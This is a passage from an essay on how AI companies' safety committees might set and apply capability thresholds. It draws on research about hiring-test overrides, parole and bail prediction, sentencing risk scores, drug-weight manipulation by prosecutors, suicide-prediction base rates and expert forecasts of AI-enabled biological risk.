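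Managers who made more exceptions got worse results. Among managers at the same location whose applicants had a similar mix of colour ratings, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (roughly ten percentage points) had hires who stayed about 6% less time. The test also helped less where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened tenure by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only an estimated 9% at a location with a rate one standard deviation higher.

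The managers who made the most exceptions made worse hires, even though recruiters had read the CVs and met the applicants, and so knew things the test didn't measure. If they had overruled the test only when that knowledge was good, these managers should have made the best hires, so bias or error must have outweighed the extra knowledge. A more direct check comes from applicants who were passed over but got a job at the firm in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed about 14% longer than the red. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer than the yellow, but that estimate is too noisy to be strong evidence.

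Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, which they could measure for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. So managers don't appear to have been accepting shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers.

The study wasn't an experiment, and its data showed who started work but not who had turned down an offer. A manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. This should happen less often when there are at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held when Hoffman and colleagues kept only those cases.

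The finding is strong evidence against frequent overrides in this kind of work. It doesn't show that recruiters' private knowledge is worthless or that a firm should forbid all exceptions. The average override rate was 22%, so most of these managers were overruling the test far more often than they would have come across evidence as plain as a hip cast. The study therefore doesn't show how well a manager would do by overruling the test only on evidence that plain.

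The hiring study is also a poor match for a safety committee. Its rule was fitted to the records of earlier workers, and no AI company has such a record for catastrophic misuse. Hoffman and colleagues also expect private knowledge to be more useful in skilled and complex work. They cite research in which expert reviewers of scientific proposals recognised quality that didn't show in CVs or other numbers. Judging what a new model can do seems closer to reviewing a proposal than to hiring for a call centre.

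### Rewriting the job to suit the candidate

Hoffman and colleagues could see that managers passed over better-scoring applicants, but not how the managers justified it to themselves. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) studied one way people justify such choices. In three experiments, participants evaluated invented applicants for stereotypically male or female jobs.

In the first, the job was police chief. One kind of applicant was streetwise, with experience in tough neighbourhoods but little formal education. The other was well educated and good at administration but had spent little time on the street. Uhlmann and Cohen varied whether each record belonged to a man or a woman. They asked evaluators how strong the applicant was on each qualification and how much that qualification mattered for the job.

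Evaluators saw the same strengths in a man and a woman with the same record, but disagreed about what the job of police chief required. Those who read about an educated man thought education more important for the job than those who read about an educated woman did, and overall the evaluators favoured the men. In the second experiment, the job was professor of women's studies, and the evaluators' criteria favoured women.

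The third experiment tested a remedy. Some evaluators rated the importance of each qualification before they learned the applicant's sex, and others did so afterwards. The discrimination disappeared among those who rated the qualifications first.

This result matches the advice to fix criteria early almost exactly, but the evidence for it is weak. The samples were small, and a much larger study did not find the original bias. That study, *Creative destruction in science* (2020) by Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues, combined materials from the first experiment with some from a 2007 follow-up. Male evaluators favoured the female candidates by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Evaluators as a whole did not adjust the hiring criteria to suit either sex. Of the 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to discriminate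 against women.

Tierney and colleagues think that some men now overcorrect because they are afraid of looking sexist, especially if they have taken part in similar studies before. Evaluators who considered themselves highly objective chose criteria that favoured the women, so people may still adjust the criteria to suit whoever they prefer, even though the preference has changed. This fits the original idea, but the pattern comes from one subgroup. Tierney and colleagues also didn't rerun the third experiment, so the claim that committing to criteria early removes discrimination in hiring still rests on the 2005 result.

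Committing to criteria first has better support outside hiring. For the 2019 dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole asked people to evaluate research on whether home care or day care is better for children. Some of this research assigned children to one or the other at random, and some used statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other ways. Participants tended to reject the method of a study that contradicted what they already believed, unless they had said which method they trusted before seeing any results.

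Ebersole's sample also included parents whose beliefs and wishes conflicted, because they thought home care was better but used day care or expected to. An earlier, smaller study had found that such people favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. When Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data, they found the opposite. These parents sided with their beliefs over their wishes, so there was no wishful thinking that committing to criteria in advance could remove.

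There is fair evidence that committing to standards in advance stops people from adjusting them to fit what they believe, but much weaker evidence that it stops people from adjusting them to get what they want. An AI company needs both protections, because staff who sincerely think their new model is harmless may dismiss a worrying test result, and so may executives who would lose money from a delay.

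### What each protection needs

Scoring formulas and criteria fixed in advance can't substitute for each other. Suppose a panel scores two candidates for police chief out of 5 on street experience and on education. Alvarez gets 5 for experience and 2 for education, and Brown gets 2 and 5. With equal weights, they tie at 7. If experience counts double, Alvarez wins 12 to 9, and if education counts double, Brown wins 12 to 9. A panel that picks the weights after seeing these scores can apply its formula consistently and still hire whichever candidate it liked from the start.

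Fixing the weights in advance prevents a panel from changing them between candidates. If the panel agrees only on its criteria and then judges holistically, it may still give street experience great weight for one candidate and nearly overlook it for the next.

Committing to criteria in advance, like using equal weights, works from the first case and needs no outcome feedback. But a panel that commits to a useless criterion will treat Alvarez and Brown even-handedly and be no better at choosing a police chief, and without feedback it won't learn that the criterion is useless.

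Committing to a criterion early works only if people can apply it in just one way. In the experiments, the applicants' records were clear, and a study either assigned children at random or it didn't, so people had little to reinterpret once they had committed. Real panels tend to commit to qualities like "leadership", which they can find in almost any candidate they like. A formula has the same weakness if the people who score its inputs already know whom they want to hire.

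Employers can close some of these gaps with a structured interview. Every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and interviewers score each answer against a written description of a poor, adequate or good answer, ideally separately and before they discuss the candidate. This fixes fairly specific criteria in advance and produces scores that a formula can combine. How the scores are combined still matters. In one of the samples that Kuncel and colleagues collected, Borman (1982) had assessors score future military recruiters in structured interviews and practical exercises. An equal-weight combination of the scores correlated 0.39 with performance in training, while the assessors' own overall judgments correlated 0.30. With 47 people, that difference could easily be chance, though it is in the same direction as in the larger samples.

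OpenAI's High threshold in biology has the "leadership" problem. It depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help, and a committee can adopt that wording a year in advance but still decide how much help is meaningful after seeing the test results. The company could instead specify that the threshold is crossed when novices with the model complete twice as many steps of a laboratory procedure as novices without it. That would leave much less to argue about afterwards, but someone would still have to explain why the danger becomes serious at doubling. If the company later raised the figure, outsiders would want to know whether it had learned something about the risk or just disliked a result.

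## Bail, parole and drug sentencing: overrides, missing outcomes and manipulated measurements

Between October 1977 and May 1978, members of Pennsylvania's parole board interviewed 1,035 prisoners who were about to become eligible for release. A board member typically spent five to ten minutes on the prisoner's file, which held recommendations from the prison staff and the board's case analyst. After the interview, the member rated the prisoner's prospects and recommended for or against parole. In the 743 cases that ended in a clear yes or no, the board granted parole 84.7% of the time and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one case.

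In *Evaluation, Diagnosis, and Prediction in Parole Decision Making*, Carroll, Wiener and colleagues (1982) followed 838 prisoners for a year after their release. About a quarter failed, mostly by going back to prison or absconding. Interviewers had rated each prisoner's prognosis, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. None of these ratings predicted any of the outcomes, and neither did the recommendations of the prison staff or the case analysts; the largest correlation was 0.06. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) use this study to introduce the debate about formulas and judgment in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*.

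The board relied most on prisoners' behaviour in prison and the case analyst's advice. Its five members agreed with the analyst in 90% to 97% of their cases. Prisoners who broke prison rules were more likely to break parole rules, for example by failing to report to an officer, but no more likely to be convicted of a new offence.

The board may still have had sensible reasons for its decisions. Pennsylvania gave prisoners no time off for good behaviour, so the hope of parole was one of the few things that kept order in its prisons. A board member may have refused parole to a troublemaker to enforce discipline, then recorded a poor prognosis to match the decision. Carroll and colleagues could not tell how often this happened.

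### What a weak formula is good for

The parole board's own researchers built a formula from the type of offence, the number of past convictions and the number of minor rule violations during the last year in prison. Its predictions correlated 0.22 with failure on parole. The interviewers had all three facts, so the formula outperformed them with less information, as in most of the clinical studies.

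Yet the formula's yes-or-no predictions were right no more often than those of someone who assumed that every parolee would succeed. Both results can be true because the formula predicts success for nearly everyone. With a failure rate of 25.5% and a correlation of 0.22, its predicted risks have a standard deviation of 0.22 × √(0.255 × 0.745), or about 0.10, so most parolees get a predicted risk between roughly 16% and 35%. A parolee's predicted risk would have to be about two and a half standard deviations above the average to exceed 50%, the point at which the formula predicts failure.

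The formula can still rank people. A parole office that can closely supervise only 100 people would do better to choose the 100 people with the highest scores than to follow the interviewers' ratings. But the ranking doesn't determine how much risk is too much for release, so the board has to decide that some other way.

Formulas for predicting crime have stayed weak enough that some researchers doubt they beat people at all. Dressel and Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that many American courts use, was right 65% of the time. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeats the experiment and gets much the same result under the original conditions, in which participants learned after each answer whether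 they were right. When the new experiment withheld that feedback, the formulas were clearly more accurate than the participants. The version without feedback is the better guide to judges and safety committees, because neither group learns after every case whether its decision was right.

### Judging the people nobody released

The Pennsylvania follow-up covered only people released on parole in the state, and it lost 34% of the prisoners whose prognosis the interviewers had rated poor, against 10% of the rest. If the missing prisoners would have done badly, the interviewers' predictions were better than they looked. They can't have been much better, because the two-thirds of prisoners with a poor prognosis who were released did about as well as everyone else.

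The gap is much wider in bail decisions, where a judge chooses whether someone who has been arrested waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that defendant would have come back to court. The record therefore can't show whether a judge jailed only dangerous people or only harmless ones.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), when they trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases. Their main outcome was failure to appear in court, the only risk that New York law then required judges to consider. They could check the algorithm's predictions for released defendants. But they couldn't assume that jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved the same way, since the judge might have seen something in the courtroom that wasn't in the records.

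They got around the problem by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. Courts assign bail cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge and a strict one see similar defendants. Suppose each hears 100 cases. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court. By jailing ten more people, the strict judge prevents four missed appearances.

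The algorithm can now pick the ten defendants with the highest predicted risk from the 90 the lenient judge released. If six of those ten missed court, jailing all ten would have left 80 people free and 12 missed appearances. The strict judge released the same number of people from a similar group, so the algorithm would have had two fewer missed appearances. Because all 90 defendants were released, their outcomes are known, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed defendant would have done.

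This method can identify defendants whom a lenient judge should also have jailed, but not which of the ten jailed defendants should have gone free. The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm re-decides every case, so the simulation has to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved. In it, the algorithm cuts crime (which here includes missing court) by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cuts the jail population by up to 41.9% with no more crime. Kleinberg and colleagues tested how much these results depended on their estimates and still found large gains.

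Later work supports the basic finding but suggests that not all judges make these errors. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, whose research is covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, estimates that at least 20% of New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants will misbehave. The true share could be much higher.

An AI company that withholds a model never finds out what people would have done with it, just as a judge who jails a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. The company learns little more by releasing the model with safeguards. Carroll and colleagues point to the same problem in parole, where close supervision may keep the riskiest parolees out of trouble.

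The closest AI equivalent of a lenient judge is a competitor that releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards, or a company that releases a model to some customers before others. Companies could learn something about common harms from these differences. For example, if one company blocks a kind of request that another allows, investigators might compare how often each model turns up in fraud cases.

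I expect the comparison between lenient and strict companies to fail for the harms that capability thresholds address, for reasons that don't arise in a bail court. Models aren't assigned to companies at random, and two models with similar test scores may differ in the ability that matters. Criminals can also move to the least protected model, whereas defendants can't choose a lenient judge. The largest obstacle is that the method counts bad outcomes among released cases. Thousands of released defendants miss court, but if no released model has yet contributed to a catastrophe, the lenient company and the strict company both have a count of zero.

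### Risk scores in real courtrooms

In the New York simulation the algorithm decides every case, but real courts give the score to a judge, who can ignore it. People often ignore rules even when they know how good the rules are. In an experiment described by Dawes and colleagues, participants had to say which of two candidates had won baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the player from the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 correct answers. The average participant got fewer, and those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who didn't, apparently because they used the rule less.

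A 2011 Kentucky law made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants they released rose only slightly. These changes then faded as judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial went up a little instead of down.

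In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it also set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison. Its sentencing commission used the records of 1,500 offenders to build a points system for the risk of a new felony conviction, and set the cut-off so that the lowest-risk quarter would fall below it. From July 2002, judges across the state received a cover sheet for each offender who scored below the cut-off, with a ticked box recommending an alternative punishment.

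*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just below the cut-off with those just above it, who were otherwise much alike. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The advice therefore affected sentencing, but judges followed it in only 44% of the cases where they received it, and their use of the scores seemed to decline over the years.

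The number of nonviolent offenders behind bars did not fall. Judges apparently read a missing tick as a warning and became harsher with everyone above the cut-off, which cancelled out the leniency below it. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that this shift towards imprisoning riskier people reduced crime. Their main estimate is that new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point.

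Part of the explanation is that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the best formula Stevenson and Doleac could build explained less than 3% of the variation in it, equivalent to a correlation below about 0.17. The rest of the explanation is age. Being under 30 added 13 points to an offender's score, while having been in prison or jail five times or more added nine. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider young people less to blame for what they do, and they continued to do so after the scores were introduced. Offenders under 23 then became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older offenders, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

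In the version of their paper published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac simulate strict adherence to the recommendations and find that it would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. This is a fairer comparison than setting New York's simulated gains against Virginia's actual ones, since the two places used different formulas for different decisions. The judges' overrides did deprive Virginia of some of the benefit it had hoped for. But in many of them the judges were pursuing a goal that the formula left out, whereas the hiring managers' exceptions seem to have been failed predictions.

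A safety committee can run into the same confusion. Suppose it concludes that a model hasn't crossed a threshold, partly because members think that delaying the release would let a less careful competitor take the market. That may be a good reason to release the model, but it has no bearing on how dangerous the model is. Unless the committee records its judgment of the danger separately from its judgment about the competitor, others can't later check the first judgment or tell a mistake about the model from a decision to accept the risk.

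The commission designed Virginia's other risk score to allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders, and it gave judges no new permission to be lenient. Yet after the score was introduced, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is far worse for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. Stevenson and Doleac hypothesize that a low score helps judges defend a lenient sentence if the person reoffends. This fits the result better than the idea that judges had learned something new, because the score ranked offenders without giving any of them a probability of reoffending.

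A rule-out test could have the same effect in an AI company. A committee that is uneasy about a model may release it more readily if the score is below the alert threshold, even when the test is too weak to justify the added confidence. Judges have a reason to be too strict, because they may end up in the newspapers if they release the wrong person but rarely hear about it if they jail the wrong person. A company's incentives instead favour early release, since a delay costs money straight away and the harm from a premature release may never be traced back to the decision.

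### Drug weights and the 280-gram line

Judges have much less freedom to depart from a mandatory minimum sentence than to ignore a risk score. Under American federal law, trafficking more than a threshold weight of a drug brings at least ten years in prison. In August 2010, Congress raised the threshold for crack cocaine from 50 to 280 grams through the Fair Sentencing Act, to narrow the gap with powder cocaine, whose threshold was 5,000 grams.

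Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, examined the weights that courts recorded before and after the change. Before 2010, cases did not cluster at 280 grams. After 280 grams became the threshold, the share of cases at or just above it jumped. Rounding is a less likely explanation for this cluster than for one at 50 grams, because 280 is an unusual figure.

Tuttle checked data on drug use and selling, drug seizures and state convictions, and found nothing to suggest that dealers had started carrying more or that police had started pursuing bigger sales. The cluster did appear in the prosecutors' own case files, and about 20% to 30% of prosecutors were responsible for it. Tuttle found that the extra cases at 280 grams were mainly ones that prosecutors would previously have recorded at between 60 and 280 grams. An earlier researcher had suggested the opposite, that such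 clusters form when prosecutors and defendants bargain a larger weight down to the threshold.

The prosecutors could do this within the rules. The sentence depends on the total weight a defendant was responsible for trafficking, which can be far more than the police found. Prosecutors can use an informant's account of earlier sales, or attribute a whole group's sales to each member of a conspiracy. When the seized amount doesn't reflect the scale of the offence, the sentencing guidelines require the court to estimate the total. Someone caught with 90 grams could plausibly be responsible for 200 grams or for 300, and only 300 guarantees ten years.

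The increase was much larger for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white ones. Before 2010, recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams were nearly identical across these groups, so a difference in how much they sold is unlikely to explain the gap. Age, education, criminal history and the amount seized did not explain it either. A measure of racial animus in each state accounted for most of it, which Tuttle treats as suggestive evidence of prejudice among prosecutors. The new law shortened sentences overall, but by less than it would have if recorded weights had not changed.

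Mandatory minimums are meant to reduce discretion, and they do limit the judge, but in these cases the discretion moved to the person estimating the weight. It was harder to see there because a prosecutor who records 285 grams appears to be reporting a fact, whereas a judge who chooses a ten-year sentence has to defend it in open court.

Not every fixed cut-off attracts this kind of manipulation. Stevenson and Doleac looked for it in Virginia, where a prosecutor or probation officer filled in the score sheet, and saw no obvious clustering of scores around the cut-offs. This is probably because judges could disregard the result and most of the points came from facts that are hard to distort, such as age and past convictions. But people may still be able to avoid a measurement they can't easily change. Some eligible offenders never received a score, and officials at the sentencing commission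 said this was more likely when the prosecutor had already agreed a sentence with the defence.

AI capability tests are closer to the drug weights than to Virginia's score sheet. A model's result depends on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use, how hard the testers work to draw out its abilities and when they stop. Each choice can be reasonable on its own, but a team under pressure to release the model can make all of them in ways that lower the score, without falsifying anything. As with the drug weights, the people doing the measuring have an interest in the result, although a company usually wants to stay below the threshold and the prosecutors wanted to exceed it.

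Manipulation would also be much harder to detect in an AI company. Tuttle needed many cases and a change in the law to show that the cluster at 280 grams was not natural. A company that tests a few models a year produces too few scores to show such a pattern. A single score just below a threshold might reflect either manipulation or the model's actual ability.

The drug cases suggest that requiring stronger proof and using an outside fact-finder can limit manipulation. In June 2013 the Supreme Court held in *Alleyne v. United States* that facts triggering a mandatory minimum need stronger proof, and that a jury must weigh them if the case goes to trial. In the prosecutors' files, the share of cases between 280 and 290 grams dropped from 9.1% in 2011 to 2013 to 6.8% in 2014 to 2016, so the ruling seems to have reduced the practice without ending it.

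An AI company copying this remedy would have to reverse the burden of proof. Requiring stronger proof restrained prosecutors because they were trying to show that a defendant was above the sentencing threshold. For an AI company, the convenient conclusion is that its model is below the threshold, and demanding strong proof that the model has crossed it makes that conclusion easier to reach. The equivalent safeguard is to require strong proof that the model is still below the threshold, and to have someone outside the company check that proof.

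## Rare and unprecedented events: suicide prediction and forecasts of AI-enabled biological attacks

About a quarter of Pennsylvania's parolees failed within a year, so anyone who predicted success for all of them would have been right about three times out of four. The rarer an event is, the harder it is to be more accurate than someone who always predicts it won't happen. A psychiatrist who predicts that no patient will die by suicide this year will be right about nearly all of them, but will miss every patient who does die that way.

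Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, worked out what this means for a cutting score, the score at which a clinician starts treating someone as a case. They considered a test efficient only if it led to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. Rosen (1954), in *Detection of Suicidal Patients*, had already used suicide to illustrate the limits on predicting any infrequent event.

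Suppose 100,000 people take a test for suicide risk, and 100 of them will die by suicide in the coming year. The test flags 80% of those 100 people and clears 90% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

Of the 10,070 people flagged, 80 (0.8%) are cases. The test classifies 90% of people correctly. Clearing everyone without a test would classify 99.9% correctly, so by Meehl and Rosen's standard, using the test is worse than not using it.

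Statisticians call the 80% the test's sensitivity and the 0.8% its positive predictive value. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen noticed that their colleagues tended to treat the two as the same number. Here that mistake would exaggerate a flagged person's risk a hundredfold. A safety committee could make the same mistake with a biology test for AI models. Even if nearly every model that can help build a weapon scores high, most high-scoring models may be unable to help.

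Low scores can mislead in a different way, by making a test look more informative than it is. Of the people the test cleared, 99.98% were safe, but so were 99.9% of the whole group, so a coin toss would have done almost as well. If an AI company reports that every model below its alert threshold has turned out harmless, the record may simply reflect how rare dangerous models have been.

The likelihood ratio makes it easy to apply the example to another group. It is the share of cases the test flags (80%) divided by the share of everyone else it flags (10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a case by 8. In this group, the odds rise from 1:999 to 8:999, a probability of 0.8%, as before. In a clinic where one patient in ten is a case, a flag from the same test raises the odds from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of 47%.

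### Suicide models after seventy years

Hospitals now have far better data than Rosen did, but the rarity of suicide still largely determines the results. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from 17 studies of more than 14 million people. Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most, no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide.

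*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, but only 0.26% of the patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days. The model would be very useful to a hospital deciding which patients to focus on, but a doctor who took a high score as a prediction of death would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

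Machine learning has not removed the problem. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies with about 249,000 cases in 35 million records. The likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9, close to the 8 in the example, and the algorithms did no better than older checklists. Spittal and colleagues also calculated what a ratio of 10 would mean for different groups. In the general population, where about 0.01% of people die by suicide in a year, 0.1% of those flagged would do so. Among people who have just left hospital after harming themselves, 2% die by suicide, and 17% of those flagged would. In that same group, 16% harm themselves again, and 66% of those flagged would.

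Some studies report much better numbers because their samples make the event look common. Researchers often build a sample that is half cases and half healthy comparisons. Edgcomb (2023), for example, tested a model on 600 children treated in emergency departments, 47% of whom were self-harm cases, and 90% of the children the model flagged were cases. If only 1% of the children had been cases, the same model would have been right about roughly 10% of those it flagged. An AI company would get equally inflated figures if it tried a warning test on a set of models, half of which it had deliberately made dangerous.

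Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They would rather give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a needs assessment, treatment for any risk factors that can be changed, and aftercare. The equivalent for AI would be to put basic safeguards on every capable model instead of trying to pick out the dangerous ones.

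Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think critics put far too much weight on positive predictive value. This value changes with the cut-off, and the right cut-off depends on what happens to patients who score above it. If being flagged does a patient no harm and the treatment has other benefits, a low value may not matter. They would prefer models that give each patient a probability, so that doctors could set different cut-offs for different decisions.

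That only works if the probabilities are right. A model is calibrated if, of the patients it gives a 2% risk, about 2 in 100 go on to have the predicted outcome. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* (Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found 167 models. The developers had checked calibration for 15, and other researchers had tested only 14 on new groups of patients. The review identifies five that predicted well in new groups, though Fazel helped to develop OxMIS, one that it singles out for good calibration. For most of the models, then, a hospital would have little reason to believe the probabilities.

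### When a weak warning is worth acting on

The two camps largely agree about the size of the numbers and disagree about what to do with them. A simple rule helps. A precaution pays when

probability × share of the harm it prevents × loss > cost.

The precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the product of the loss and the share prevented. This break-even probability can be very low.

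*Accuracy requirements for cost-effective suicide risk prediction among primary care patients*, by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, calculates how high suicide risk must be for two treatments to be worth their cost in American primary care. Staying in contact with a patient costs $96 a year and cuts suicide attempts by 17%. Cognitive behavioural therapy costs $1,088 and cuts them by 53%. Contact is worth paying for if at least 0.07% of the people flagged would otherwise die by suicide, and therapy if at least 0.2% would. Therapy costs about eleven times as much, but its threshold is only about three times as high because it prevents about three times as many attempts.

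The test in the example easily exceeds both thresholds. Although more than 99% of its alarms are false, the 0.8% that are correct would be enough to justify therapy for everyone it flags. Meehl and Rosen's standard, which counts correct decisions, is therefore the wrong one here, because it treats a needless phone call and a missed suicide as equally bad mistakes.

The rule also works for a company that is unsure about a model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that such AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. On average, that would mean 12,000 more deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion.

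Suppose a company's tests lead it to estimate a 5% chance that its new model has this ability. It could add a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests or hold the model back for a year. The costs and shares of harm prevented in the table are invented. The pause prevents only 60% of the harm because rivals may release similar models in the meantime.

| | Filter | One-year pause |
|---|---|---|
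| Cost | $50 million | $30 billion |
| Share of harm prevented | 50% | 60% |
| Expected benefit at 5% | $2.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Break-even probability | 0.1% | 50% |

At a 5% chance that the model has the ability, the filter is worth fifty times what it costs, while the pause would lose $27 billion. The filter also halves the harm, so once it is in place, the pause would save only $30 billion and just break even, even if the company were certain that the model had the ability.

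A company therefore needs to be far surer before it pauses than before it adds a filter. Most capability thresholds describe an ability but don't specify how confident the committee must be that the model has it. If the same finding triggers both inexpensive safeguards and a pause, the committee has to use one level of confidence for both, and it will either pause too readily or wait too long to add the safeguards.

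The arithmetic is easy to abuse, though. Executives could argue that rivals will release an equally dangerous model anyway, and so estimate that a pause would prevent 10% of the harm instead of 60%. The break-even probability would then exceed 100%, and no evidence about the model could justify pausing. The executives would be exercising discretion through an estimate that looks technical, much as happened with the drug weights. The company also bears most of the cost of a pause, while strangers would bear most of the loss from an epidemic, so a calculation that counted only the company's losses would recommend far too little precaution.

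### Getting a probability without a base rate

The suicide researchers could count deaths, but there is no count of epidemics caused with the help of AI, so any estimate of their probability has to come from someone's judgment. Structured expert elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such judgments with as little distortion as possible.

The organisers first write questions that will have a definite answer, such as whether a human-caused epidemic will kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Each expert answers before hearing from the others. Combining the answers cancels part of the experts' independent errors, as averaging did for the five judges in the clinical example, but leaves the errors they share. Some organisers then show the experts the group's answers and arguments and let them revise their own answers.

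Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed the best-known method for giving some experts more weight than others. Along with the real questions, every expert answers test questions from the same field whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, the expert gives a best guess and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. If an expert's ranges contain the truth for nine of ten test questions, they are about the right width. An expert whose ranges contain it for only four is overconfident and gets little or no weight. Anyone could get all ten by giving enormous ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. The organisers then use the weights to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

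Weights chosen this way will look good on the questions used to choose them, so a fair check sets the weights with some of the test questions and scores the combined answer on the rest. When Cooke and others have done this with dozens of past panels, performance weights have usually beaten equal weights, but not on every panel, and by a smaller margin than on the questions used to set the weights. Because these checks need questions with known answers, they can't show that an expert who is good at estimating measurable quantities is also good at judging the chance of something that has never happened. A company could still add test questions to an internal poll, such as the one in which Anthropic asked 16 of its staff about automated AI research.

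### What forecasters said about AI and epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The main question was how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be in 2028, both in general and if AI gained particular abilities. Williams and colleagues report the median answer, which gives every expert the same weight.

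| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| As above, with safeguards on AI and screening of synthetic DNA orders | 0.4% |

The experts thought precautions could remove most of the added risk. Lowering the probability from 1.25% to 0.4% would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average, since the question covered only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses the same change in probability, 0.85 percentage points, but estimates 12,000 deaths because it allows for much larger epidemics. The rule for precautions requires an estimate of the loss as well as the probability, and the difference between these two death estimates comes entirely from the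 loss.

The small differences between the scenarios probably mean little. The median expert's forecast was higher for an AI that does well on a virology test (1.5%) than for one that enables half of non-experts to produce a living virus (1.25%). The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of wider abilities, but it seems at least as likely that people find it hard to distinguish between probabilities this close.

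Williams and colleagues could check one part of the forecast almost immediately. Most participants in the survey expected that AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for help with laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. They had teams of virologists take the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

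If the experts meant what they had said, the estimate for 2028 should then have risen from 0.3% to 1.5%. A later survey suggests it didn't. Some months after o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists a similar question in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, even though this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage.

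The two panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But it does fit a natural tendency to decide, when AI passes a test years early, that the test was easier, or further from real danger, than it had seemed. That may be correct. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, by SecureBio, one of the organisations behind the test, points out that the test does not measure hazard as such. But a company can react the same way when a model crosses a threshold the company set in advance.

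Parry and colleagues also found that forecasters, who had underestimated how quickly AI would master the written test, overestimated how useful it would be in the laboratory. They asked their 77 forecasters to predict the results of a trial of whether AI helps novices carry out three laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete all three, but 5.2% did. Superforecasters came closest, at 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

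Of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk when they learned the result, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues had also scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, which resembles the first half of Cooke's method. The 15 best performers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. Their median estimate was 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it.

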